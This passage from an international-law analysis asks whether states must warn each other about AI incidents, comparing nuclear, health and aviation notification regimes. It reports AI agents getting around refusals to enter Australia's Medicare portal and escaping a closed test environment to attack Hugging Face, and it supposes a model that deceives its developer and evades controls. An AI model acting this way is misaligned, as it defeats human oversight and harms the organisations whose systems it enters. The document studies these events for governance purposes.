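OpenAI's agents had also visited American government sites. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that the company said on 25 September it had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments. An American agency notified about its own website would not have learned from that notice about Australia's Medicare incident. Albanese did not know about the other cases when he made the Medicare incident public, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*.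 The two governments may each have been dealing with part of the same problem without knowing it.

#### The threshold of harm

The harm was small. OpenAI said the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". The agent also left files on the server, but the government found no wider compromise of the agency's network.

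On these facts, the incident does not reach the 2001 articles' threshold of significant harm, and it had no evident physical consequences. It also falls well short of the *Tallinn Manual*'s threshold of serious adverse consequences. Australia could argue that the risk was greater than the harm, because an agent that gets around a refusal on a statistics site might also get around one on a system that holds patient records. That is a good reason to want the incident data, but the legal argument needs evidence of what else the agent could have reached. In Silala, the Court rejected Chile's claim for lack of evidence of a significant risk.

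#### The right affected

Australia could say that the access infringed its sovereignty over a government system. Marles described the agent's entry as unauthorised. The African Union would consider unauthorised entry by a state enough to infringe sovereignty, but the United States and Britain would not consider it enough alone. Germany probably wouldn't find an infringement either, given how little damage the agent did.

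Australia's own position on cyber operations does not help it much. In 2017 Australia said that a state that knows of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory, and can stop it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so. The Medicare access was apparently over before anyone at OpenAI knew of it, and no evidence suggests that a government directed it.

Albanese criticised OpenAI for its delay when he announced the incident. He promised a review, possible law enforcement action and new legislation, but did not accuse the United States of breaking international law. His opening statement is therefore not evidence of a customary duty to warn, though governments have many reasons not to quarrel with an ally in public.

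Even a conviction in Australia over the agent's conduct would not establish that the United States owed Australia a warning. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the conduct broke no current Australian law, but the only official statement in the report is that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

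#### Delay

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and informs the national cyber security centre |
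| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 22 September | Australian officials hold a technical meeting with OpenAI |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the incident |

The email came twelve weeks after the access and about four weeks after OpenAI had recorded the incident. The company attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable, especially in a review of that size, but a company can send a provisional warning and correct it later. Others might have found the weakness in the portal during the delay.

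OpenAI also chose a slow route by writing to a mailbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before, so the company had access to the top of the government. It is also unknown whether Altman knew about the incident at that meeting. Australian officials then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese newspaper report, cites the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, as saying that the government did not fully understand what the agent had done until the meeting on 22 September.

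None of this delay counts automatically against the United States. If a duty like the one in Article 17 applied, it would begin when the American government learned of an emergency, and that date is unknown. But if the reasoning in Pulp Mills applied, OpenAI's email would not have fulfilled such a duty for the American government.

A more basic difficulty is that the danger was in Australia by August. The agent had finished its work in June, and only a weakness in an Australian system remained. The minefield, by contrast, lay in Albanian waters, and only Albania could warn of it. The United States was therefore no longer letting anyone use its territory to harm Australia, unless OpenAI was still running similar agents without adequate controls. Australia would do better to rely on the voluntary norm about reporting security weaknesses, which fits these facts closely but creates no legal obligation.

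The Medicare case would be a weak one for a duty to warn even if the missing facts favoured Australia, because the harm was slight and Australia's right was uncertain. The result could be different if the agent had disabled a hospital's systems and American officials had known that similar agents were still running. Australia could then invoke considerations of humanity as well as the obligation concerning territory, and the threshold of harm would no longer be a serious obstacle.

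Companies had no clear duty to tell Australia either. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion. In November the Australian government promised to make reporting compulsory. Such a law would give Australia a claim against the company and would apply whether or not the US government knew of the incident.

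### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face was much more serious. OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the company's live systems. Two months later, Altman called it the most severe event OpenAI had seen. But it gives weaker grounds for a dispute between states than the Medicare case, because an American company's agents attacked another American company. The main victim could turn to American law, and no foreign government could claim that the agents had entered its computers.

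Other states may still have had reason to want a warning. Developers in many countries use Hugging Face to store and download models, so an intruder there might affect them too. A foreign government making this argument would have to show that the attack created a significant risk for people or systems on its territory, and what the US government knew that OpenAI had not already made public on 21 July.

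OpenAI's disclosure gave governments everywhere some warning that experimental agents could escape and attack others, but it did not mention that one had already been inside Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI discovered this only through the review it began after the Hugging Face attack, so until August even a fully cooperative American government would have had to find the Medicare incident itself to know about it.

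## Nuclear, health and aviation rules on sharing incident information

Even if the customary duty to warn covered the Medicare incident, it would not specify how quickly the United States had to tell Australia, which office to contact or what information to include. States have settled these points for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and air crashes. The main texts are the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations of 2005, and Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation. They would cover an AI fault only indirectly, for example if the fault caused a radioactive leak.

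| | Nuclear accidents | Health emergencies | Air accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another state | An event that may be a public health emergency of international concern, under the test in Annex 2 | An accident, or a "serious incident" in which an accident was highly probable |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | Within 24 hours of the state's assessment | With a minimum of delay; a preliminary report within 30 days for most larger aircraft |
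| Content | Time, place and nature at once; then the cause, the release, the weather and protective measures, as far as known | Available health information, such as laboratory results, cases, deaths and measures taken | Aircraft, operator, time, place, casualties, damage and dangerous goods, as far as known |
| Recipient | States that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The World Health Organization (WHO) | The states where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and made, and usually the UN's aviation agency |
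| Confidentiality | The notifying state may supply the follow-up details in confidence | WHO normally withholds a notification from other states until set conditions are met, such as its own confirmation | Investigators keep cockpit recordings and witness statements for the investigation, with an exception |
| Compliance | No state has accepted responsibility for a large release in 2017 | China answered WHO late in January 2020 | Many final reports are late or never appear |

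### Four months after Chernobyl

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union took nearly three days to disclose the accident. According to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), governments then completed the notification treaty unusually quickly, in four months. Fifty states signed it on 26 September, and it entered into force a month later.

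The negotiators could build on guidelines for reporting nuclear accidents, which the IAEA had published in 1984 and the Soviet Union had helped to draft. When a reporter asked what difference the treaty would have made in April, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that contamination would leave the country. If he was right, the treaty might not have produced an earlier warning, because the state where an accident happens is the first to judge whether it could affect other states.

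The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to report accidents at its own facilities and at those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", including private companies. This duty applies even if the company's conduct is not attributable to the state. However, the state has to pass on only the data "then available" to it, so it may have little to send if the operator has told it little.

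### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The treaty's list of covered facilities and activities includes every nuclear reactor, "wherever located", but leaves out nuclear weapons. For accidents outside the list, Article 3 provides only that states "may notify". Many governments objected, and the five recognised nuclear powers responded by pledging to disclose such accidents if they seemed likely to affect a neighbouring country.

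The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2002), which collects the parties' declarations, shows how differently governments understood this pledge. India called the omission of weapons a serious defect and ratified only because of the five powers' "solemn assurances", which it treated as having "equal validity with other international commitments". Egypt and Sri Lanka described the same assurances as a readiness to notify "on a voluntary basis".

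The International Court of Justice held in 1974 that a public promise can bind a state that intends to be bound. That intention is hard to show from the wording of the nuclear powers' promises to report accidents. The Resident Representative of China to the IAEA (1986) wrote that China would notify certain nuclear accidents "on a voluntary basis", and the United Kingdom declared that it "would in practice notify" accidents at military facilities.

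It is also difficult to check whether the powers have kept their commitments. Hansard (1996), the British parliamentary record, records a minister's statement that no accident with a British nuclear weapon had ever required a warning to a foreign government. He added that the terms of Britain's separate arrangements with particular states were classified.

A 2019 dispute over a different treaty shows how little a voluntary arrangement can require. After an explosion at a Russian naval test range, Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sharing data from Russian stations in the nuclear test-ban monitoring network was "entirely voluntary". ABC News reported that a spokesperson for the test-ban organisation agreed that sharing was voluntary because the treaty was not fully in force.

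Negotiators of an AI treaty would probably face the same choice between covering military models, which might keep out the states that have them, and excluding those models with a voluntary promise alongside. Excluding them could attract more states, but it would give other states no right to a warning about some of the most dangerous systems.

Some governments also thought the reporting threshold for civil accidents was too high. Italy and Saudi Arabia wanted states to report every accident, including those that stayed within one country. The Netherlands asked for voluntary reports of any accident that required emergency measures outside the plant. The conference referred such proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

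The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. A party can normally take an unresolved dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice after a year, but the treaty lets states opt out, and the United States, Russia, China and France had all done so by 2002.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

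In September and October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that forms in nuclear fuel. The IAEA asked 43 states in the region whether they knew of a cause, and none reported one. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, said no incident had occurred at any of its sites.

Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, compared air filters from Vienna used before, during and after the release. The ruthenium isotope ratios on the filter used during the release matched a mixture of natural ruthenium and spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Together with weather models, this pointed to an accident during the reprocessing of spent fuel, most likely at the Mayak plant in the southern Urals. Hopp and colleagues described the release as probably the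 largest accidental one ever from civilian reprocessing.

European regulators also traced the cloud to the area between the Volga and the Urals, according to *Release of Ruthenium-106* by ENSREG, their joint group. ENSREG asked Russia about taking measurements on site but did not receive a positive answer. An international commission set up by a Russian institute met in January and April 2018 but reached no joint conclusion.

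Even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that it did not break the treaty. A state must report a release only if it could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state, and ENSREG describes the amounts in Europe as small. But the treaty also covers releases that "may" have such effects, so a large release at the source could require a warning before anyone knew where the wind would take it. No court or arbitrator has considered the question.

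Other countries could detect the ruthenium because it drifted onto their filters. If an unreleased AI model escapes its developer's controls during a closed test, foreign governments may have no comparable evidence unless the model reaches one of their systems.

### Outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, the older health regulations required states to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China told WHO about the outbreak on 11 February 2003, after recording 305 cases and five deaths. The delay was damaging, but it did not breach the reporting rule, which did not cover SARS.

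The 2005 Regulations therefore cover any event that may become a public health emergency of international concern, meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. Annex 2 contains the test. A state must always report smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza, and SARS. For other events its officials ask four questions:

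1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other states will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of a health event if it answers yes to any two of the four questions in Annex 2. It must do so within 24 hours of assessing the event, so a slow assessment delays the deadline. The Regulations limit this problem by requiring states to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

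WHO may act on unofficial reports, such as news stories or messages between doctors, without waiting for a state to notify it. It must first ask the state concerned to verify them, and the state then has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the state refuses WHO's offer to work together, WHO may share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough.

This procedure produced the first information about COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO's monitoring system picked up a report from a disease-alert network. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and again on 2 January. Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow for an initial reply. A breach of the notification rule in December is harder to prove, because it depends on when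 China's authorities assessed the outbreak and what local officials had told them.

WHO's member states asked for an independent review of the response to the pandemic. In May 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the alert system was too slow and that the Regulations hindered rapid action more than they helped it. The panel thought WHO could have declared an international emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to send investigators at short notice. It did not rule on whether China had broken the law.

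States adopted a more modest set of amendments on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to support compliance. They kept the 24-hour rule and gave WHO no right to investigate without the state's consent. Amendments to the Regulations bind every party that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected these in July 2025, saying they interfered with its right to make its own health policy, and Italy also rejected them. They entered into force for most other parties on 19 September 2025. Rejecting the amendments does not by itself release a state from the older text, including its duty to notify.

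The American objection suggests that a duty to report AI incidents would be easier to defend as a separate promise than as part of a wider set of rules.

### Investigating an air crash without blame

Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft crashes normally investigates and notifies the states connected with the aircraft. Those states must send any relevant information they have. The state where the aircraft was designed may appoint a representative to the investigation, with advisers from the manufacturer.

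A similar rule for AI would suit the invented hospital in Singapore well. The hospital would see the injured patient, Singapore would open an investigation, and the United States would then have to supply what it knew about the model. The nuclear treaty would be a less helpful model here, because under it the state whose own facility has the accident acts first. An American company could hardly be expected to recognise an accident in a Singaporean ward from a log of questions about doses.

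An investigation under Annex 13 aims only to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators keep cockpit recordings, witness statements and similar records out of other proceedings unless a competent authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. Pilots and engineers have more reason to admit mistakes if prosecutors cannot easily obtain their statements. Police and courts can still conduct their own inquiries.

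Annex 13 also covers near misses, which it calls serious incidents. A near miss can reveal a fault before the fault kills anyone, but the company or crew involved may be the only people who noticed.

States usually report crashes quickly, since crashes are hard to hide, but they are less reliable about explaining what caused them. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has complained that governments published final reports on only a little more than half of recent accidents. The rules are also not fully uniform, because a state can notify the UN's aviation agency that its own practice differs from part of Annex 13.

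A crash is especially difficult to investigate when the investigating state caused it. On 8 January 2020 Iranian missiles hit a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Iranian officials first blamed a technical fault, then admitted three days later that Iran had shot the plane down. Specialists in France did not read the flight recorders until July. Iran's final report, in March 2021, blamed an error by an air-defence unit, and Canada's safety investigators said the report did not explain the underlying causes. A rule for AI might need to let another state lead the inquiry if the government that would normally lead it had built or operated the model.

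### Why AI is harder to fit

Countries can measure radiation in the same units, but AI incidents have no agreed measure of severity. Definitions, including those in legislation, also differ on whether an incident must involve harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of an expert meeting in December 2025, compares four of them. Suppose a model in ordinary use tries to deceive its developer and evade its controls, but harms nobody. This could be an incident for the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of alleged harms and near misses, and a hazard for the OECD. It could also be a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It would generally not be a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act, which requires harm.

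Numerical thresholds are easier to apply but can miss a lot of harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that SB 53 sets its thresholds at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both. The EU's term "serious harm to a person's health" would cover smaller events, but developers have no agreed way to measure seriousness.

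Some harm also has no clear beginning. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused these signs. A rule requiring a report whenever such signs existed would apply every day, while one based on single events might never apply. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal level and reporting unusual increases, as banks do with losses from fraud. Companies would then have to agree on what to count and publish figures regularly.

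A second difficulty is that companies hold the evidence. A developer may be the only one who can see that its model has helped someone design a weapon, but it usually will not see what that person does next. If a law requires reports only after harm is confirmed, the company cannot tell whether it must report, and a government that could investigate the harm does not know the model was involved. Gomez and colleagues see this as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

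The health rules partly address this by requiring states to build the capacity to detect and assess outbreaks. An AI treaty could require each state to make companies report incidents to a national authority within a fixed time. Without such a requirement, a 24-hour deadline for governments might start months late or not at all. Unofficial sources could sometimes help too. Gomez and colleagues found that intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors had uncovered Russian influence campaigns that left no clear sign in developers' systems. Journalists are much less likely to discover what happened in a closed test.

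Incident data can also reveal capabilities. A full account of how a model got past its safeguards could help others do the same, whereas a report of a reactor leak does not teach anyone to build a bomb. The account could also show a rival government what an unreleased model can do. Separating the first warning from the details, as the nuclear treaty does, could reduce this problem. The IAEA passes the basic notification to all parties, while the notifying state may supply the later technical information in confidence. An AI warning could identify the affected product and include steps users can take to protect themselves, but leave out the questions that triggered the fault. This would work less well if the capability's existence were itself secret.

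### Proposed thresholds for an international response

The Future Society's meeting brought together 36 experts from 12 countries. Its summary recommends compulsory reports of severe incidents, voluntary reports of near misses, and secure channels for incidents that affect several countries. The organisers stress that these ideas had support in the discussions but did not represent a consensus. Voluntary reporting of near misses would be weaker than the aviation rule and would let companies withhold early signs of trouble.

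*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) proposes a more exact test, with eight criteria and three possible results. "Escalate" means that governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. The paper classes some events as "escalate" before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole danger.

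A version of the hospital case shows how the test works. Suppose an American developer discovers that its model sometimes recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. The company's logs contain 40 such answers, sent to hospitals in the United States, Singapore and Brazil. One patient in Ohio became ill and recovered, and the company knows of no other injury. The hospitals use the model through the company's servers.

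1. **Did AI contribute to the incident?** Yes. The Ohio doctor followed the model's advice, even though the doctor made the final decision.
2. **Is the subject excluded, as military uses may be?** No.
3. **Did the model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?** No, so the case does not escalate immediately.
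4. **Do several events share a cause?** Yes. The 40 answers come from one fault, so officials assess them together.
5. **Has recognised harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?** One patient suffered physical harm, but a single illness followed by recovery probably falls below the "severe" level.
6. **Does containing the problem require international coordination?** Probably not, because the company can correct the model on its own servers.
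7. **Has permanent damage in one country affected others?** No.
8. **Has a near miss revealed a fault that could affect other systems or countries?** Yes. The other 39 answers could have injured patients in three countries.

The result is an alert, which means that Singapore should receive the information but governments do not need to organise a joint response. If several patients had died and hospitals in many countries were running their own downloaded copies of the model, the fault would be more severe and harder to contain, which would probably lead to escalation.

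The original case falls far below SB 53's thresholds for deaths and damage. But if officials applied the four questions in the health regulations by analogy, they could find that the fault was unexpected and had a significant risk of affecting patients abroad. Those two answers would be enough to require notification within 24 hours, however mild the first injury was.

Gomez and colleagues tried their test on ten cases, most of them documented incidents. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The test worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. Its results for gradual harm depended heavily on judgment. Sexualised deepfakes and psychological harm to chatbot users both escalated once the assessors grouped many small events. But under the scale's numerical descriptions, neither reached the "severe" level in any single category. Two governments using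 the same test could therefore disagree about whether to issue a warning, and ten cases are too few to show how often this would happen.

The Hugging Face attack would probably have required immediate escalation under the test, since OpenAI's agents had escaped a closed environment. The Medicare incident is less certain, because an assessor might treat the agent's getting around the blocks as a loss of control or as a near miss that required only an alert. Either result would have supported telling Australia sooner than OpenAI did, if someone had been reviewing the logs in June.

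States also need a designated recipient for reports of incidents that meet the threshold. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but states have not created one with a mandate to receive incident notifications and pass them on. The AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 connects only those two governments, so it would not on its own bring a warning about the dosing fault to Singapore.

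## What states have agreed about sharing AI safety information

States can warn one another about AI risks without an international AI agency. They can promise to do so in a treaty, a UN resolution or a short statement after a summit, and between 2024 and 2026 they used all three forms for AI. What other states can demand under such a text depends first on whether the commitment is legal or political.

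### When a text binds

In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. Qatar and Bahrain had long disputed islands, shoals and their maritime boundary, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. According to the minutes, the mediation would continue until May 1991, after which the parties could take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar did so in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes merely recorded the state of the talks, and its foreign minister said he had never intended to commit his country to a binding agreement.

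The Court rejected this objection in Qatar v. Bahrain (1994). It reasoned that a treaty can have any name, and that its status depends on its actual terms and the circumstances in which states drew it up. The minutes listed commitments to which the ministers had consented, rather than just summarising a discussion, so they created rights and obligations. Bahrain's foreign minister could not sign such a text and later say he had meant only a political understanding. It also made no difference that Qatar had waited six months before registering the minutes with the UN.

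The minutes were signed, but even an unsigned press statement may count as an international agreement. In 1978 the Court considered a communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had issued to the press without signing or initialling it. The Court knew of no rule that would prevent a communiqué from being such an agreement, but it found that this one did not commit the two states to go to court.

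In 2017 the Court treated a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya as a treaty, partly because it had a clause on its own entry into force. In 2015 an arbitral tribunal found that a 2002 declaration by China and the states of South-East Asia, on conduct in the South China Sea, was only political. The tribunal looked for a clear intention to create rights and obligations, and considered how the signatories had later described the declaration. (China rejects the tribunal's authority.) This approach is consistent with Qatar v. Bahrain, where the Court declined to ask what the ministers had intended, if "intention" means what the text and circumstances show rather than what a minister privately thought.

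A text can pass this test and still require very little, so its wording matters as much as its status.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a treaty, since states have to ratify it and it sets conditions for entry into force. Under Article 25, the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information between themselves" about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This expressly includes risks and effects that have arisen in research and in the private sector.

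In Article 25, "shall" makes the exchange of information compulsory, but "as appropriate" lets each party judge, at least at first, what to send and when. The article works as an obligation of conduct. It sets no deadline and names no document that a party must send, so a party could not breach it the way Uruguay breached its river treaty, by skipping a prescribed step.

Parties must still use this discretion in good faith, as under the UN Charter, so a party that exchanged no information for years would probably breach the article.

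The subject matter also doesn't cover all AI safety information. A fault that makes a model give dangerous advice on doses threatens patients' lives, so it easily counts as an effect on human rights. An evaluation showing that a model helps with biological weapons should count for the same reason. An agent that copies aggregate statistics from a government portal is a harder case, because it is not obvious whose rights it has affected.

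The convention has several exemptions, and they do not all work in the same way:

- **National defence.** Matters relating to national defence fall outside the convention altogether.
- **National security.** A party does not have to apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.
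- **Research.** The convention does not generally apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exemption is "without prejudice" to the paragraph on exchanging information, so a party could not refuse to discuss the result of a pre-release test merely because the model was still in development. Without that wording, the exemption would seem to exclude unreleased models, which are the ones other governments know least about.

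The security exemption is the more serious obstacle. It refers to activities related to protecting national security, so on a natural reading it covers an intelligence agency's model but not a company's commercial chatbot. A government might argue that testing the chatbot for weapons risks is also a security activity, particularly if its own agency ran the tests. The convention provides no court to settle such disputes, and parties must negotiate or choose another peaceful means, which can include the conference of the parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined.

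The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It was not in force at the end of 2025. More European ratifications can bring it into force there, but they cannot bind the states with the most frontier companies. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden, but it would become a party only by ratifying, which would be hard to reconcile with the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance. China took no part in the drafting and can join only by invitation, once the convention is in force. Singapore is in the same position, so Article 25 would not help it in the hospital case even if the United States ratified.

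### UN resolutions and the bodies they created

The UN's texts reach every member state, but as recommendations. The General Assembly adopted the main ones without a vote.

| Text | Main sponsor or origin | What it encourages states to share or support |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | United States | Ways for users and outsiders to report weaknesses, misuse and incidents; good practice in governing AI |
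| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | China | Knowledge, policy experience and training, and technology on mutually agreed terms, mainly for developing countries |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | UN Summit of the Future | A common scientific understanding of AI, through a new panel and a new dialogue |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Follow-up to the Compact | Existing research, through the panel; good practice and lessons learned, through the dialogue |

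Resolution 78/265 comes closest to covering the sharing of incident data. It encourages mechanisms that let users and third parties report technical weaknesses and, as appropriate, AI incidents after a system's development, testing and deployment. A form on a company's website could be such a mechanism. The resolution does not provide for governments to share these reports with each other. It also uses the qualifier "as appropriate", and it is not binding.

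By proposing the resolution, which more than 120 states co-sponsored, the United States supported incident reporting as good policy. But the word "encourages" is weak evidence of a duty under customary international law, and later American statements against UN control of AI make it harder to treat the resolution as the start of one.

Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries, does not call for sharing incident data. Its phrase "mutually agreed terms" allows states and companies to refuse to share their technology.

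UNRIC's *Committing to the responsible use of artificial intelligence in the international sphere* describes the Global Digital Compact as a comprehensive framework for digital cooperation and AI governance. The Compact led to two new bodies, and General Assembly resolution 79/325 set out how they work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American opposition. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and other participants can compare good practice and lessons learned. The resolution scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. It also provided for a summary by the co-chairs, which would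 not be legally binding.

The panel slightly strengthens the argument from Article 56 of the UN Charter, because a state in Singapore's position can now accuse another state of failing to support a UN process on AI risk. However, the panel only reviews existing research and cannot require governments or companies to hand over documents. If it asked a government for unpublished incident data, the government would at most have to consider the request seriously. It might not have to do even that, since the Charter's drafters had in mind action by the UN's main organs rather than requests from a group of experts.

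The 2024 resolutions and the mandates of both bodies also cover only the non-military domain. States similarly left weapons out of the 1986 treaty on notification of nuclear accidents, but in that case the nuclear powers at least made voluntary promises alongside it.

None of these texts sets up a procedure for one government to alert another to an AI incident. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, lists the lack of early-warning mechanisms among the gaps in international AI policy, and says such gaps let malicious actors operate without consequences.

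### The network of AI institutes

Governments have mostly exchanged technical findings through their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. In May 2024, ten governments and the EU signed a statement of intent in Seoul to link this work. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

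The original purposes of the network of AI safety institutes covered all three kinds of AI safety information. When the British government announced the Seoul statement, it said that the institutes would share information about models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and would monitor AI harms and safety incidents. The members have cooperated most on methods, for example by testing models jointly.

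A "statement of intent" is unlikely to count as a treaty, because it announces what the signatories mean to do, and governments choose the phrase to avoid the language of obligation. A later agreement between two institutes could be binding. Under Qatar v. Bahrain, a title such as "memorandum" would not prevent a government from being bound if it had authorised its institute to promise specific reports by specific dates. The institutes have little reason to make such promises, since much of what they know comes from companies that cooperate voluntarily and might stop if a foreign government could demand the results.

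The network might still be more useful to the invented hospital in Singapore than any of the UN texts. Singapore's institute could call its American counterpart, which might already have tested the model or be able to ask the developer about the fault. But the American institute could decline to help without breaching any obligation in the statement of intent. China is not a founding member, so the network does not connect the two leading AI powers. The United States and China began to build their own arrangement in 2026.

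### The US–China incident channel

President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. The subject came up again on 20 September, when the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met He Lifeng, who oversees Chinese economic policy, for trade talks in New York. Bessent then told reporters that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent did not explain how the system would work. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges between the two teams as candid, in-depth and constructive.

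#### Two announcements

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished "without a formal AI agreement". A few hours later, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

The fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology. The next exchange is due by November 2026, and the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

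China published its own version on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they match almost word for word. Both provide for a dialogue and for a channel. The differences are small:

- The American text has the countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agree on its establishment.
- The American text puts the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese text puts it "in" November.
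- The American text refers to "super intelligence" throughout, and the Chinese text to AI.

Trump claimed that Xi liked the new term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The Trump administration uses the term to mean AI in general, so the two texts probably concern the same technology. But the term ordinarily means a system far more capable than people, so a government that did not want to report an accident with a modest model could argue that the term doesn't cover it.

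#### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. His prepared remarks, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports them, went further than the fact sheet. He expected the dialogue to advance in Shenzhen, where the leaders would meet again during a summit of Pacific economies. He also expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in charge of the technology. He said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

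Good testing practice is part of safety research, so Bessent was describing more than an emergency line. But he did not promise to share evaluation results. An American official could explain how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons without revealing how any American model had performed.

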